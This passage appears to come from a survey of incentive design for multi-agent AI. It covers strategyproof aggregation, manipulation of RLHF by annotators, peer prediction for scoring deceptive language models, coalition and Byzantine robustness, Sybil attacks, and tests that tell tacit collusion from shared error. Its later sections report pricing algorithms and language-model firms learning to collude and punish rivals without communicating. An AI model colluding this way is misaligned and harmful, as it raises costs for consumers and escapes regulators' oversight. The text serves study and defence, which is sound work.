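The scheme reduces accuracy only slightly, but it can be unfair. If firms honestly report estimates of 9, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12 and 14, the firm that reported 14 pays a net 7.8C, while each firm that reported 11 receives 2.7C. These payments average out to zero if no firm knows in advance that its data are unusual. A firm that does know may decline to join, even though its data could be the most useful to the group. The scheme also requires every firm to value money and accuracy on a common scale.

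When firms can't exchange money, the server can punish a suspicious report by returning a noisier estimate. Dorner and colleagues had to correct their theorem about this method because it overlooked firms that ignore the server's estimate and rely only on their own data. The punishment doesn't hurt such a firm, so it can sabotage the others without limit. They found the gap while trying to check the proof by computer with a language model's help. The corrected theorem assumes that every firm gives the server's estimate some weight.

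In training over many rounds, large enough fines provably keep the noise below any chosen level. The proof assumes a loss function with a single minimum and firms that choose their noise levels in advance. The experiments dropped the first assumption by training a neural network on handwritten characters from 3,597 writers. Each writer counted as a competitor, and a third of them could add noise. These writers gained by adding noise when there were no fines, but did best by adding almost none when fines were large enough. Even at the highest fine tested, 90 per cent of honest writers paid less than 0.006 in fines on average. For comparison, heavy noise raised the model's loss by 0.042.

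Agents still gained by adding noise to their reports when the server used a median instead of a mean, though they needed more noise to do the same damage. Fines based on a report's distance from the median stopped them from adding noise.

*Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024) uses balanced payments to make sending nearly truthful gradients the best choice for agents whose data differ. Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, consider agents that would rather let others bear the cost of supplying data. Their rule calculates how much each agent should contribute and pays it the exact cost of that contribution, which makes the rule strategyproof.

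### Annotators who misstate their preferences

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compare pairs of answers, the developer fits a reward function to their choices, and training steers the model towards answers with a high reward. An annotator who wants the model to favour a particular view can gain by misreporting which answer they prefer.

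*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses a finding by Siththaranjan and colleagues that the usual method can amount to a Borda count, in which an answer earns a point for every rival ranked below it. Suppose two annotators rank four answers in the order A, B, C, D, and a third ranks them B, A, C, D. A wins with 8 points to B's 7. If the third annotator falsely ranks A last, A drops to 6 points and B wins.

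*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that methods designed for annotators with different tastes have the same weakness. In one example, answer a scores 0.5 on each of two features, while answer b scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second. One annotator values only the first feature and the other only the second. If both report honestly, the model learns to give answer a, because its total value is 1 and that of answer b is 0.75. If the first annotator pretends to dislike the second feature as much as she likes the first, the reported totals become 0.5 for answer a and 0.75 for answer b, so the model learns to give answer b. She gains 0.25 and the other annotator loses 0.5. In the worst case, a single strategic annotator can make the model almost worthless to the group by exaggerating a preference about a feature that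 nobody cares about.

Making the method strategyproof also severely limits how much satisfaction it can guarantee annotators. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/n of the best achievable average satisfaction for n annotators. They treat the training method as a voting rule and apply a classical theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. That voter may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, and the two options may be useless to all.

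Their own method avoids this limit by adding an assumption. It works in four steps:

1. Estimate from each annotator's comparisons how much weight that person gives to each feature.
2. Surround each estimate with a region that probably contains the true weights.
3. Collect every coordinate-wise median that could result from weights in those regions.
4. Choose the policy that does best if the least favourable of those medians is correct.

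The added assumption is that the model can adjust every feature independently. If the weights were known exactly, the method would then turn each feature up when its median weight is positive and down when it is negative. If most annotators want a feature turned down, an annotator who wants it turned up can't change the sign of the median on their own. The assumption is strong, because features such as thoroughness and brevity conflict in practice.

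Because the weights are only estimates, a little room for profitable lying remains. With d features and M comparisons per annotator, the possible gain is of order √(d/M), multiplied by a factor that is small only if the comparisons cover every kind of behaviour that a lie might produce. The loss of average satisfaction is at most of order

√(d/n) + n√(d/M),

apart from logarithmic factors and another factor for coverage. The first term is the cost of using a median instead of a mean, and it shrinks as more annotators join. The second term grows with n, so doubling the number of annotators requires four times as many comparisons from each to keep that term the same. The factor n in this bound remains even if all the annotators want exactly the same thing. The theorems also assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, whereas developers usually fit neural networks.

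### Paying for reports that nobody can check

Some agents have no stake in the result but may misreport to avoid work. A grader who is paid the same for a guess as for a careful mark has little reason to mark carefully. When checking reports against the truth is impractical, a designer can use peer prediction, which pays agents for reports that match or help predict other agents' reports.

The simplest scheme pays two graders 1 each if they agree and nothing otherwise. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of how this fails. On a random essay, both graders see good work with probability 0.4, both see poor work with probability 0.3, and they differ with probability 0.3, so honest graders earn 0.7 on average. Honesty is an equilibrium, because whichever quality one grader sees, the other has probably seen it too. But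 if both always say "good", they earn 1 every time without reading anything. This is also an equilibrium, called uninformative because the reports don't depend on what the graders observed.

Dasgupta and Ghosh fixed this by using several tasks. The graders still earn 1 for agreeing on a shared "bonus" essay, but they lose 1 if one grader's report on a second essay matches the other's report on a third. Matches between different essays show how often the graders would agree by habit, so they gain only by agreeing more often than that on the shared essay.

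| Strategy | Agreement on the same essay | Agreement on different essays | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.7 | 0.505 | 0.195 |
| Both always say "good" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One always says "good", the other is honest | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Both say "good" if the word count is even | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row assumes that half the essays have an even word count. The case in that row breaks the scheme's assumption that graders can tell essays apart only by quality. Shnayder and colleagues cite work on this danger by Gao and colleagues, who propose checking a random fraction of reports against the truth.

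The repair also assumes that the graders don't know which essay is the bonus one and care only about their payment. A restaurant owner who rates a rival's food has another motive, which peer prediction doesn't remove. If there are more than two possible reports, seeing one grade must also make every other grade less likely for the second grader. On a five-point scale, a grader who sees a 1 may well expect a colleague to say 2, so both can earn more by reporting 1 whether they see a 1 or a 2. Shnayder and colleagues tested this last condition on 325,523 assessments by students in online courses. It held for about a third of the questions with three grades and for none of those with more.

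Their alternative, the Correlated Agreement mechanism, also rewards pairs of different grades that tend to occur together. No strategy then earns a higher reward than honesty, and reporting without looking always earns less. The designer must know which grades tend to occur together, or estimate this from many tasks.

A stronger property is that honesty maximises an agent's expected payment whatever the others do. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) describes schemes that achieve this by paying for the mutual information between two agents' reports. Even then, honesty is guaranteed to earn more than uninformative reports only if the agent believes that the others are honest. If everyone else always says "good", their reports contain no information, and honest reports earn no more than uninformative ones.

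### Peer prediction between language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to score language models' answers without an answer key. A separate and possibly much smaller model, the expert, estimates how likely participant t's answer Aₜ is, before and after reading participant s's answer Aₛ. Participant s earns

log Pr(Aₜ | Aₛ) − log Pr(Aₜ),

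added up over all the other participants and experts. An informative answer should help the expert guess what others will say, including their mistakes. If everyone always gave one stock answer and the expert knew it, both probabilities would be 1 and the score would be zero.

In one experiment, researchers first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using an expert with only 0.135 billion parameters. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of a judge model with 7 billion parameters. In tests of detecting deception, judge models did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert.

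Under the main theorem, honesty is an equilibrium that gives every agent at least as high a payoff as any other equilibrium. The theorem assumes that all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs about how answers are distributed, which Qiu and colleagues call unrealistic. A second theorem instead assumes large pools of participants and experts whose beliefs come from a common population, and it guarantees only that agents gain little by lying.

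The experiments also fall short of these conditions because the expert doesn't adapt to the participants' strategies. A fixed expert that has read one copy of a stock answer could well assign a higher probability to a second copy, and would then reward the participants for repeating it. In the training experiment, only one of the four participants was instructed to deceive. The theorems likewise cover only lies by one participant at a time, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem.

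## Coalitions and protocols that withstand them

Under a strategyproof rule, no agent can gain by lying alone. But agents that can communicate may plan a lie together, so a group also needs protocols that no coalition can gain by breaking.

Game theorists call an agent's complete plan of action its strategy. Let σ be a list of strategies, one per agent, and let uᵢ(σ) be agent i's average payoff when everyone follows that list. The list is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. For every agent i and every alternative strategy τᵢ,

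uᵢ(σ₋ᵢ, τᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(σ),

where σ₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone except i.

### Two agents that gain together

Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern (2011), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, use a small game to show that a Nash equilibrium can fail when two agents act together. Each agent chooses 0 or 1. If all choose 0, each earns 1. If exactly two choose 1, those two earn 2 each and the rest earn nothing. In every other case, nobody earns anything. Everyone choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that switches alone cuts its payoff from 1 to 0. But two agents that switch together double their payoffs. In a group of seven, the pair gains a total of 2 and the other five agents lose a total of 5.

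An equilibrium is k-resilient, in their definition, if no coalition of up to k agents can deviate in a way that makes all its members better off. For every coalition K of at most k agents and every joint plan τ_K, at least one member i must have

uᵢ(σ_{−K}, τ_K) ≤ uᵢ(σ).

A Nash equilibrium is 1-resilient, but the equilibrium in this game is not 2-resilient. Checking 3-resilience in a group of seven requires considering 63 coalitions and every joint plan each could adopt, which makes the property hard to test in trained agents.

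Some games have no 2-resilient equilibrium. Suppose three agents divide 3 units of money, and any division that two of them name takes effect. If one agent is due a positive share, the other two can both gain by agreeing to split that share between them. If no agent is due anything, any two can gain by splitting the unclaimed money. Nash proved that an equilibrium always exists when agents deviate alone, and Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern suggest that the lack of a similar theorem for coalitions may explain why game theorists have studied resilience so little.

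In an earlier paper with the same main title, Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006) set a stricter standard, under which no member of the coalition may gain, even if other members lose. Later papers call this strong k-resilience.

The difference matters when coalition members can pay each other. Suppose a joint deviation earns one agent 5 more and leaves its partner 1 worse off. The 2011 definition allows this, because the partner would refuse. But if the first agent pays the partner 2, the first ends up 3 better off and the partner 1 better off. The 2006 definition rules the deviation out. If no member gains from a deviation, the coalition's total payoff does not rise, so no payments within the coalition can make everyone better off. The 2006 paper gives two further reasons for the stricter standard. An agent may hijack others or threaten them, and it does not need their consent in either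 case.

Even the stricter definition covers only payments made within the group. If an outsider pays two agents to deviate, they may gain even though the game itself gives them nothing extra. The designer then has to treat them as agents with unknown goals.

### Agents with unexpected goals

A second game from Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern resists every coalition but fails if one agent misbehaves. In this game, a group of agents is bargaining, and each earns 2 if all of them stay. Any agent that goes home earns 1, and any agent that stays after someone else has left earns 0. No coalition can gain by leaving, because 2 is the highest payoff in the game. But if one agent goes home for no good reason, all those that stayed earn 0 instead of 2.

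An equilibrium is t-immune if arbitrary behaviour by up to t agents does not make the others worse off. For every set T of at most t agents, every joint behaviour τ_T and every agent i outside T,

uᵢ(σ_{−T}, τ_T) ≥ uᵢ(σ).

Everyone staying is not even 1-immune, because a single agent who deviates can leave others worse off. Immunity limits this harm, whereas resilience limits what deviating agents can gain for themselves.

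The t agents may just want something the designer didn't expect, without being broken or malicious. On the file-sharing network Gnutella, sharing files brought users no benefit and some risk of a lawsuit, so a self-interested user would share nothing. Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern cite studies in which almost 70 per cent of users shared nothing, but the top 1 per cent of sharing machines supplied nearly half of all responses.

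An equilibrium is (k,t)-robust if it is t-immune and remains k-resilient whatever any t agents do. An equilibrium can be k-resilient and t-immune without being (k,t)-robust. Suppose agent A earns a bonus of 1 if both A and B press a button, and pressing lowers an agent's payoff by 0.1. If neither presses, neither can gain or harm the other by pressing alone, so the equilibrium is 1-resilient and 1-immune. But if B presses anyway, A gains 0.9 by pressing too, so the equilibrium is not (1,1)-robust.

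A robust equilibrium can still give agents low payoffs. In the bargaining game, an agent that goes home gets a payoff of 1 regardless of what the others do, so everyone going home is also an equilibrium. With seven agents, this equilibrium is (k,t)-robust as long as k + t is at most 6, but it gives each agent only half of what they would get if everyone bargained.

### Why costly messages rule out useful robust protocols

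Even (1,1)-robustness, which guards against one selfish agent and one Byzantine agent, turns out to be impossible for any useful protocol in which messages cost something. The proof by Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern rests on four premises:

1. The agents want to achieve something together, such as a common decision, and each of them benefits if they do.
2. They cannot achieve it unless at least one agent sends a message to another.
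3. Every message costs its sender something, however little.
4. In a (1,1)-robust equilibrium, no agent can gain by deviating, whatever one Byzantine agent does.

Suppose there is a (1,1)-robust equilibrium in which the agents achieve their purpose. By the second premise, some run of the protocol contains a message. Let i be the sender of the first message and j its recipient. Now suppose j is a Byzantine agent that never sends anything. Nothing precedes the first message, so i has no sign that j is silent and sends it anyway. Because j passes nothing on, the rest of the group would behave the same way if i never wrote to j, and by the third premise i would save the cost of the message. So i gains by deviating when j behaves this way, which contradicts the fourth premise.

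Adding agents doesn't help, because the argument involves only two of them. Making the common purpose more valuable doesn't help either, because i receives the same benefit whether or not it writes to a dead partner. One equilibrium is still robust, but in it nobody sends anything and the agents achieve nothing.

The second and third premises are hard to deny for language-model agents, which spend computation on every message they write. The fourth is easier to dispute, since agent i gains only by ignoring a partner that it doesn't know is dead. The definition counts this as a gain because it requires that no agent would regret its choice after learning who was Byzantine and what they did, but an ordinary agent chooses without that knowledge.

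The third premise also loses its force if agents ignore small gains. An equilibrium is ε-(k,t)-robust if deviations can neither raise a coalition member's payoff nor lower a bystander's by more than a small amount ε. Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern find this reasonable in practice, because an owner who wants to deviate may have to write or install new software that could itself be faulty. They describe a live-streaming system in which no selfish member can gain more than 10 per cent by deviating. It delivered almost uninterrupted video and let members join and leave freely.

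### Planning for the worst Byzantine behaviour

The BAR model, which divides members into Byzantine, altruistic and rational ones, drops the fourth premise. A rational member in this model does not need a strategy that is best against every possible Byzantine behaviour. Aiyer and colleagues assume that it expects the maximum number f of Byzantine members to be present and to act in whatever way hurts it most. It then chooses the strategy τᵢ with the best worst case, which means maximising

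min over B and φ_B of uᵢ(τᵢ, φ_B, σ_rest),

where B is a set of at most f Byzantine members, φ_B is what they do, and σ_rest is the strategy of the remaining members. Agent i now writes to j, because j may be working, and other members may be the Byzantine ones.

The backup service built on this model makes it risky for members to withhold messages. A member that doesn't receive an expected message stops dealing with the member that should have sent it. Members benefit from the service when they take their turn to propose a command, such as a request to store files. With eight members, two of them Byzantine, a proposer needs responses from five of the other seven. If the two Byzantine members refuse, it needs all five of the rest. If it once saved effort by not sending a message to one of those five, it may get only four responses.

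The service also removes a selfish member's incentive to always send a time-out notice instead of passing on a request. Aiyer and colleagues made the notice as long as the longest possible request, so sending it saves no bandwidth. A member whose notice arrives much too early or too late must send extra messages to the others as a penance.

A service with f Byzantine members needs at least 3f + 2 members in total, one more than classical agreement, because of a conflict of interest. If a proposer is slow, the others want to close its turn with a default value so that their own turns come sooner, while the proposer wants its command to survive. The protocol therefore excludes the proposer from the steps that close its turn, and the extra member takes its place. A prototype backed up 100 megabytes to ten machines in under four minutes and guaranteed recovery if three of them failed.

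This result depends on rational members being very cautious. Aiyer and colleagues justify the caution by assuming that members gain far more from the service than they give up for it, so no saving is worth any added risk of losing it. An agent that maximises its average payoff would accept some of that risk. Suppose the service is worth 1,000 to an agent, sending a message lowers its payoff by 1, and skipping the message loses the service with probability 1 in 2,000. Skipping the message saves 1 and has an expected loss of only 0.5, so this agent skips it, while a cautious member sends it. Standard reinforcement learning trains agents to maximise average reward, so the model's rational members represent them poorly.

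The BAR model gives up protection against regret as well. Byzantine members may still do anything without breaking the service's safety, but the guarantee that rational members have no reason to deviate holds only for those that assume the Byzantine members will act in the worst possible way. Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern warn that if the Byzantine members do something else, a rational member's strategy may be "painfully far from a best response." A rational member that discovered who was Byzantine might want to change its behaviour at once.

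The model also excludes coalitions of rational members and counts colluders as Byzantine. The backup service is 1-resilient in the terms used above. If three of eight members collude, they exceed the limit of two Byzantine members, and neither the incentives nor the classical guarantees apply.

To maintain their guarantees, the early BAR systems also had to keep membership fixed and make members send useless data to balance resource use. Martin (2007), in *Leveraging Altruism in Cooperative Services*, points out that these protocols forced altruistic members to behave exactly like selfish ones, which wasted their willingness to help. In his alternative, members say whether they are busy, and idle altruistic members take over work from busy ones. The protocol stays correct even if selfish members falsely claim to be busy.

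### Replacing a trusted mediator with talk

A trusted mediator makes many of these problems easier. The agents privately tell it what they know, and it computes a result and sends each agent the part that agent needs. Byzantine agreement becomes trivial, because the mediator can send everyone the same majority value. The question is when the agents can get the same outcome by talking only among themselves.

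Secret sharing illustrates what a mediator can do about selfish coalitions. Suppose seven agents each hold one share of a secret, and all seven shares are needed to reveal it. Each agent values the outcome at 1 if everyone learns the secret, 0 if nobody does, and 5 if it alone does. If the agents are supposed to reveal their shares simultaneously, an agent that withholds its share while the others reveal theirs will be the only one to learn the secret.

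The 2006 paper removes this temptation by hiding which exchange is the real one. In each round, the mediator deals new shares. With probability α they encode the secret, and otherwise they encode a blank, which the agents recognise only after combining all the shares. If anyone withholds a share, everybody stops for good. An agent that withholds therefore earns 5 with probability α and nothing otherwise, while an honest agent eventually earns 1. With α at or below 1/5, withholding does not pay. In general, every agent i needs

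α ≤ (uᵢ(all) − uᵢ(none)) / (mᵢ − uᵢ(none)),

where mᵢ is its highest payoff for any set of agents that might learn the secret. With α = 1/5, the exchange takes five rounds on average. It resists coalitions of up to six agents, because six still lack the seventh share. The paper then replaces the mediator with messages among the agents.

The protocol works only if the designer knows roughly how much an agent would gain from being the only one to learn the secret. The agents also must not know which round is the last real one, because an agent that knew would withhold its share in that round.

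Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, worked out how many agents are enough in general when messages arrive in synchronous rounds. The number depends partly on whether the group has a punishment strategy, a way for the remaining agents to leave every deviator worse off than in the equilibrium. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2019), in *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk*, then studied messages with no limit on their delay. In the table, "approximate" means that the result may differ slightly from the mediator's and that agents may gain up to a small ε by deviating. The last two columns give the smallest group that suffices against one strategic agent together with one Byzantine agent, and against a coalition of three strategic agents.

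| Timing | Sufficient n | What else the agents need | Result | k = 1, t = 1 | k = 3, t = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | n > 3k + 3t | Nothing | Exact | 7 | 10 |
| Synchronous | n > 2k + 3t | Punishment strategy, known payoffs | Exact | 6 | 7 |
| Synchronous | n > 2k + 2t | A way to broadcast the same message to all | Approximate | 5 | 7 |
| Synchronous | n > k + 3t | Cryptography | Approximate | 5 | 4 |
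| Synchronous | n > k + t | Cryptography and a trusted list of who owns which signature | Approximate | 3 | 4 |
| Asynchronous | n > 4k + 4t | Nothing | Exact | 9 | 13 |
| Asynchronous | n > 3k + 4t | Punishment strategy, known payoffs | Exact | 8 | 10 |
| Asynchronous | n > 3k + 3t | Nothing | Approximate | 7 | 10 |
| Asynchronous | n > 2k + 3t | Stronger punishment strategy, known payoffs | Approximate | 6 | 7 |

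The first row counts strategic agents the same as Byzantine ones, so it matches the classical requirement of more than 3f agents, with f = k + t. A punishment strategy lowers the number of agents required because strategic agents then avoid any deviation that might expose them. In their proof of the matching limit, Abraham, Dolev and Halpern model a strategic agent as a Byzantine process that tries to avoid detection.

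Delays make the problem harder because agents can't tell a silent agent from a slow one. Honest agents must be able to finish without hearing from k + t members, some of whom may be honest but slow. They may also wait forever for a message that nobody sent. The asynchronous protocols with punishment therefore let each agent leave a will, which is an instruction to carry out the punishment if the conversation never ends, but this works only if something outside the conversation executes it.

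*Lower Bounds on Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems with Rational and Malicious Agents* (Geffner and Halpern, 2023) proved that the exact asynchronous bound of 4(k + t) cannot be improved in general. When the number of agents is at or below such a bound, some equilibrium with a mediator has no equivalent without one. A particular group may still manage with fewer agents, as the secret-sharing example shows.

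Threats of punishment may not be believable, because carrying them out can hurt the agents that made them. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) gives the example of someone who threatens to destroy the world unless they are given a dollar. Paying is part of a Nash equilibrium, but the threat isn't believable. The paper therefore requires agents to have no reason to deviate even after something has gone wrong, and shows that coalitions of up to k strategic agents don't raise the bounds. More than 3k agents are still enough in synchronous systems, and more than 4k in asynchronous ones. Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern note that if some obedient agents will punish defectors even when it hurts them, it is in everyone else's interest to cooperate, and the punishers rarely have to act.

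All of this is consistent with the impossibility proof for costly messages, because the mediator bounds apply when messages are free. The bounds also require the equilibrium with the mediator to be robust already, so talking can preserve that robustness but cannot create it. Agents without a mediator still have to trust that nobody intercepts their messages and, in one row of the table, that the list of signatures is correct. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern acknowledge that this shifts trust from the mediator to other parts of the system.

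### Paying others to misreport

Coalitions can also manipulate an aggregation rule by stating false preferences. A rule is group-strategyproof if no group of agents can benefit by doing this. *Individual versus group strategy-proofness* identifies conditions on preferences under which every rule that prevents individual agents from benefiting by lying is also group-strategyproof.

Taking the median of single numbers is one protocol that withstands coalitions. Suppose seven robots prefer speeds of 9, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12 and 14, and the group moves at the median of their reports. To raise the median above 11, a coalition needs at least one robot that prefers 11 or less to report more than 11. That would move the group's speed further from the one that robot prefers, so it would refuse to join. The same reasoning applies to lowering the median.

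When each agent reports several numbers, the coordinate-wise median loses this protection. In the earlier example, three agents each want to spend a whole budget on a different project, and they report (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median is (0, 0, 0), at a distance of 1 from each agent's ideal, and no agent can improve on this alone. But if the first two both report (1/2, 1/2, 0), that becomes the result. Their distances fall to 0.71, while the third agent's rises to 1.22. Gradients and most other reports from learning agents have many coordinates, so strategyproofness in each coordinate gives little assurance that a rule withstands coalitions.

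Payments let a coalition profit from false reports under the median rule, even when each report is a single number. If both robots that prefer 11 report 14, the reports become 9, 10, 10, 12, 14, 14 and 14, and the median rises from 11 to 12. Suppose the robot that prefers 14 values each unit of speed at 5, while the two robots that prefer 11 value it at 1. The first robot gains 5 from the change and can pay the others 2 each. They each lose 1 from the higher speed, so all three end up better off by 1.

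Moving the median down is easier because it takes only one false report. If one robot that prefers 11 reports 9, the median falls to 10. The three slowest robots each gain 1, even if all the robots value speed equally. Each of the three can pay the misreporting robot 0.5, and the total of 1.5 more than covers its loss of 1.

Honest reporting to the median is therefore k-resilient for every k under the 2011 definition, but not even 2-resilient under the 2006 one. Quoting only the first result could mislead anyone whose agents can exchange money, computing time or favours.

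Schummer (2000), in *Manipulation through Bribes*, studies which rules prevent two agents from both gaining when one pays the other to misreport. The rules can include their own payments, based on how highly agents say they value each outcome. Schummer proves that if the agents' possible valuations are varied enough, only a constant rule, which ignores all reports, is safe from bribes. To stop bribery, a designer therefore has to restrict the agents' ability to make deals or know enough about their preferences to rule out the most tempting deals.

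### One owner with several agents

A coalition needs no negotiation or payments if one owner controls all its members, because none of them can refuse an order. Suppose the owner of the robot that prefers 14 also runs the two robots at 11. The owner can order both to report 14, even though they lose by it.

The owner can also invent members, which is called a Sybil attack. Suppose the robot that prefers 14 joins under four additional names and reports 14 under each. The group now appears to have eleven members, and the median is 12. With six additional names, the owner holds seven of thirteen votes and the median is 14. A strategyproof rule discourages agents from misreporting their preferences, but it doesn't prevent this attack, because every report matches the owner's true preference and only the number of agents is false.

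The bounds in terms of n, k and t all fail if they treat agents with the same owner as independent. Seven independent agents can replace a mediator exactly, without punishment, when one of them is strategic and another is Byzantine. If a single owner runs three of the seven, k is at least 3, and the same guarantee, still allowing for one Byzantine agent, requires at least thirteen agents. The designer has to set k to at least the number of agents that the largest owner controls, and higher if owners form alliances. Inspecting the messages won't reveal how many agents an owner controls.

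Aiyer and colleagues avoid the problem by making identities hard to obtain. A trusted authority decides who may join the backup service and ties each member's signature to a real person or machine. For students in a dormitory, the authority could be the university's identity system. For a group of colleagues, it could be a volunteer who hands out the list of signatures. The service does not support networks that anyone can join.

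Fixed identities also keep punishment effective, because losing access deters cheating only if the cheater cannot return under a new name. This applies to the backup service's penances and exclusions and to the threats that lower the mediator bounds. A group that can do without a mediator during its discussions may therefore still need someone to check who is joining.

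## Learned collusion and shared error

The coalitions in the bribery and ownership examples plan their false reports, but agents can also report the same false value without a plan. If the true value is 11 and four of seven agents report 14, they may have exchanged messages and settled on 14, which is explicit agreement. They may instead have coordinated tacitly. Without discussing it, each may have learned over many rounds that reporting 14 benefits it as long as the others do the same, and that the others retaliate against an agent that stops. Or all four may have relied on the same faulty thermometer, which is a shared error.

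The median is 14 in each case and the four reports look the same, but the remedies differ. Blocking private messages can break up an agreement but won't fix a bad thermometer, and a fine for lying doesn't help if nobody lied. To find the cause, an experimenter has to change something and see how the agents respond.

### Tests that separate the explanations

| Change | Explicit agreement | Tacit coordination | Shared error |
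|---|---|---|---|
| Cut communication from the start | The behaviour does not appear | It still appears | It still appears |
| Give each agent new partners | It stops until the new partners agree | It weakens, then returns as they learn | It continues at once |
| Replace the model behind one agent | It continues if the new agent joins the agreement | It weakens until the new agent has learned its part | The new agent may stop making the mistake; the others continue |
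| Force one agent to act differently | The others respond if the agreement tells them to | The others punish it, then return to the old behaviour | The others have no reason to punish it |
| Remove the gain from the behaviour | It loses its purpose | It fades as the agents learn | It continues |

None of these tests is conclusive alone. Agents that have already agreed to collude can continue after their communication channel is cut, so the experimenter has to cut it before they start. They may also have a hidden channel that remains open. New partners that run on the same model may behave like the old ones, so it is better to change partners and models separately. Honest agents may also react when one of them changes its report, because they treat the change as evidence. Punishment differs from this reaction because it makes the deviating agent worse off and then ends.

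### How pricing algorithms learn to punish

Economists have studied tacit coordination mainly among sellers. Two competing shops earn more if both charge high prices, but each is tempted to undercut the other. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether simple learning programs could learn to keep prices high without communicating. Each program chose one of 15 prices per round, and its memory held only the two prices from the previous round. It had no prior information about the market and no instruction to cooperate.

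The programs used Q-learning, in which an agent updates its Q-value for a price a after each round:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[π + δ · max Q(s′, a′)].

Here s is the pair of prices from the previous round, s′ is the new pair, and π is the profit just earned. The maximum is over the prices a′ that the program could charge next. α sets how fast the program learns, and δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight it gives later profits. If a rival responds to price cuts by cutting its own price, s′ leads to low profits, and the Q-value of undercutting falls.

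For example, suppose a seller earns 10 per round at the high price. If it undercuts, it earns 14 once, then 4 in each of two rounds of low prices, then 10 again. With a discount factor of δ = 0.95, undercutting gains the seller 4 at first but costs it 0.95 × 6 + 0.95² × 6, or about 11.1, over the next two rounds, so keeping the high price is more profitable. With δ = 0.35, the later loss is only about 2.8, so the seller profits by undercutting.

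Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under full competition and 1 if the sellers together act as a monopolist. Across a wide range of learning settings, Δ came out between 70 and 90 per cent.

High profits alone do not prove collusion. Calvano and colleagues point to earlier work by Waltman and Kaymak, in which programs with no memory and no concern for the future kept prices higher than programs that had both. A program without memory cannot punish anyone, so those programs had probably failed to find the most profitable strategy, which would be a shared error in the terms used here.

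To rule this out, Calvano and colleagues took control of one program for a single round and made it undercut the other. When both had been charging 1.78, with a production cost of 1 and a competitive price of about 1.47, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54 in the next round, whatever the size of the cut. After small cuts, both programs then charged less than the first undercutting price. A system that was simply returning to its usual prices would be unlikely to do this. In most cases, both programs were back at their old prices after five to seven rounds. The cut was unprofitable more than 95 per cent of the time and typically reduced the undercutting program's discounted profits by 3 to 4 per cent.

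The programs also priced almost competitively when collusion made no sense. Without memory, they earned little more than competitive profits. With δ = 0.35, Δ fell to 16 per cent, and rounding to the 15 available prices could account for up to 12 percentage points of that.

When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new rivals, Δ fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, evidently because each pair had learned its own way of cooperating. This is the effect expected of tacit coordination (see the table). Δ then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though not quite to its old level.

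The threat of punishment works here as it does in groups without a mediator, but here it keeps prices high at the buyers' expense. Such collusion is hard to police because competition law typically targets explicit agreements, and these programs collude without one.

### From simulations to markets

The programs may learn too slowly to matter. With middling settings they needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, or eight years at five minutes a round. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise much earlier and that firms could train their programs in simulation first. The experiment with new partners only partly supports this reply, since the programs had to relearn most of their coordination. In financial markets, millions of rounds could pass within days, but those markets would need a different model of supply and demand.

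The simulated market was also simple. With three sellers instead of two, Δ fell to 64 per cent, and with four to 56 per cent. Random changes in demand lowered it to between 70 and 80 per cent. Collusion weakened most when a competitor entered and left at random. Δ then fell below 60 per cent, and undercutting was profitable in a sizeable share of cases. Calvano and colleagues tried these complications one at a time, but a real market may combine them. They also left out lasting changes in a single firm's costs. When such changes are possible, a seller cannot tell whether a rival that lowers its price is cheating or has found a cheaper supplier. The same ambiguity arises when an agent reports 14, because it may have observed 14.

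Later work, such as *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), replaced these simple programs with language models. A language model has been trained on text about pricing before it sets its first price, so the objection about learning time is weaker. But shared error becomes a more serious rival explanation. Two sellers that run on the same model may choose the same high price because they reason alike, even if neither would punish the other for cutting its price. Only a test such as a forced price cut can distinguish collusion from shared error.

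*Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment from 2024 in which firms run by language models with lasting memory repeatedly decided how much of several goods to produce. The firms divided the market by specialising in different goods, although they could not communicate directly. The paper also describes work by Affonso (2026) on platforms and sellers that independently learn complementary strategies, which together exploit the biases of AI shopping assistants and harm consumers. A regulator looking for identical prices could miss both patterns, because the colluding agents do different things.

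Calvano and colleagues suspected that programs of the same type coordinate more easily, but they did not test mixed markets in detail. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) examines this question for sellers that run on different language models.

### Coordination in the Hugging Face incident

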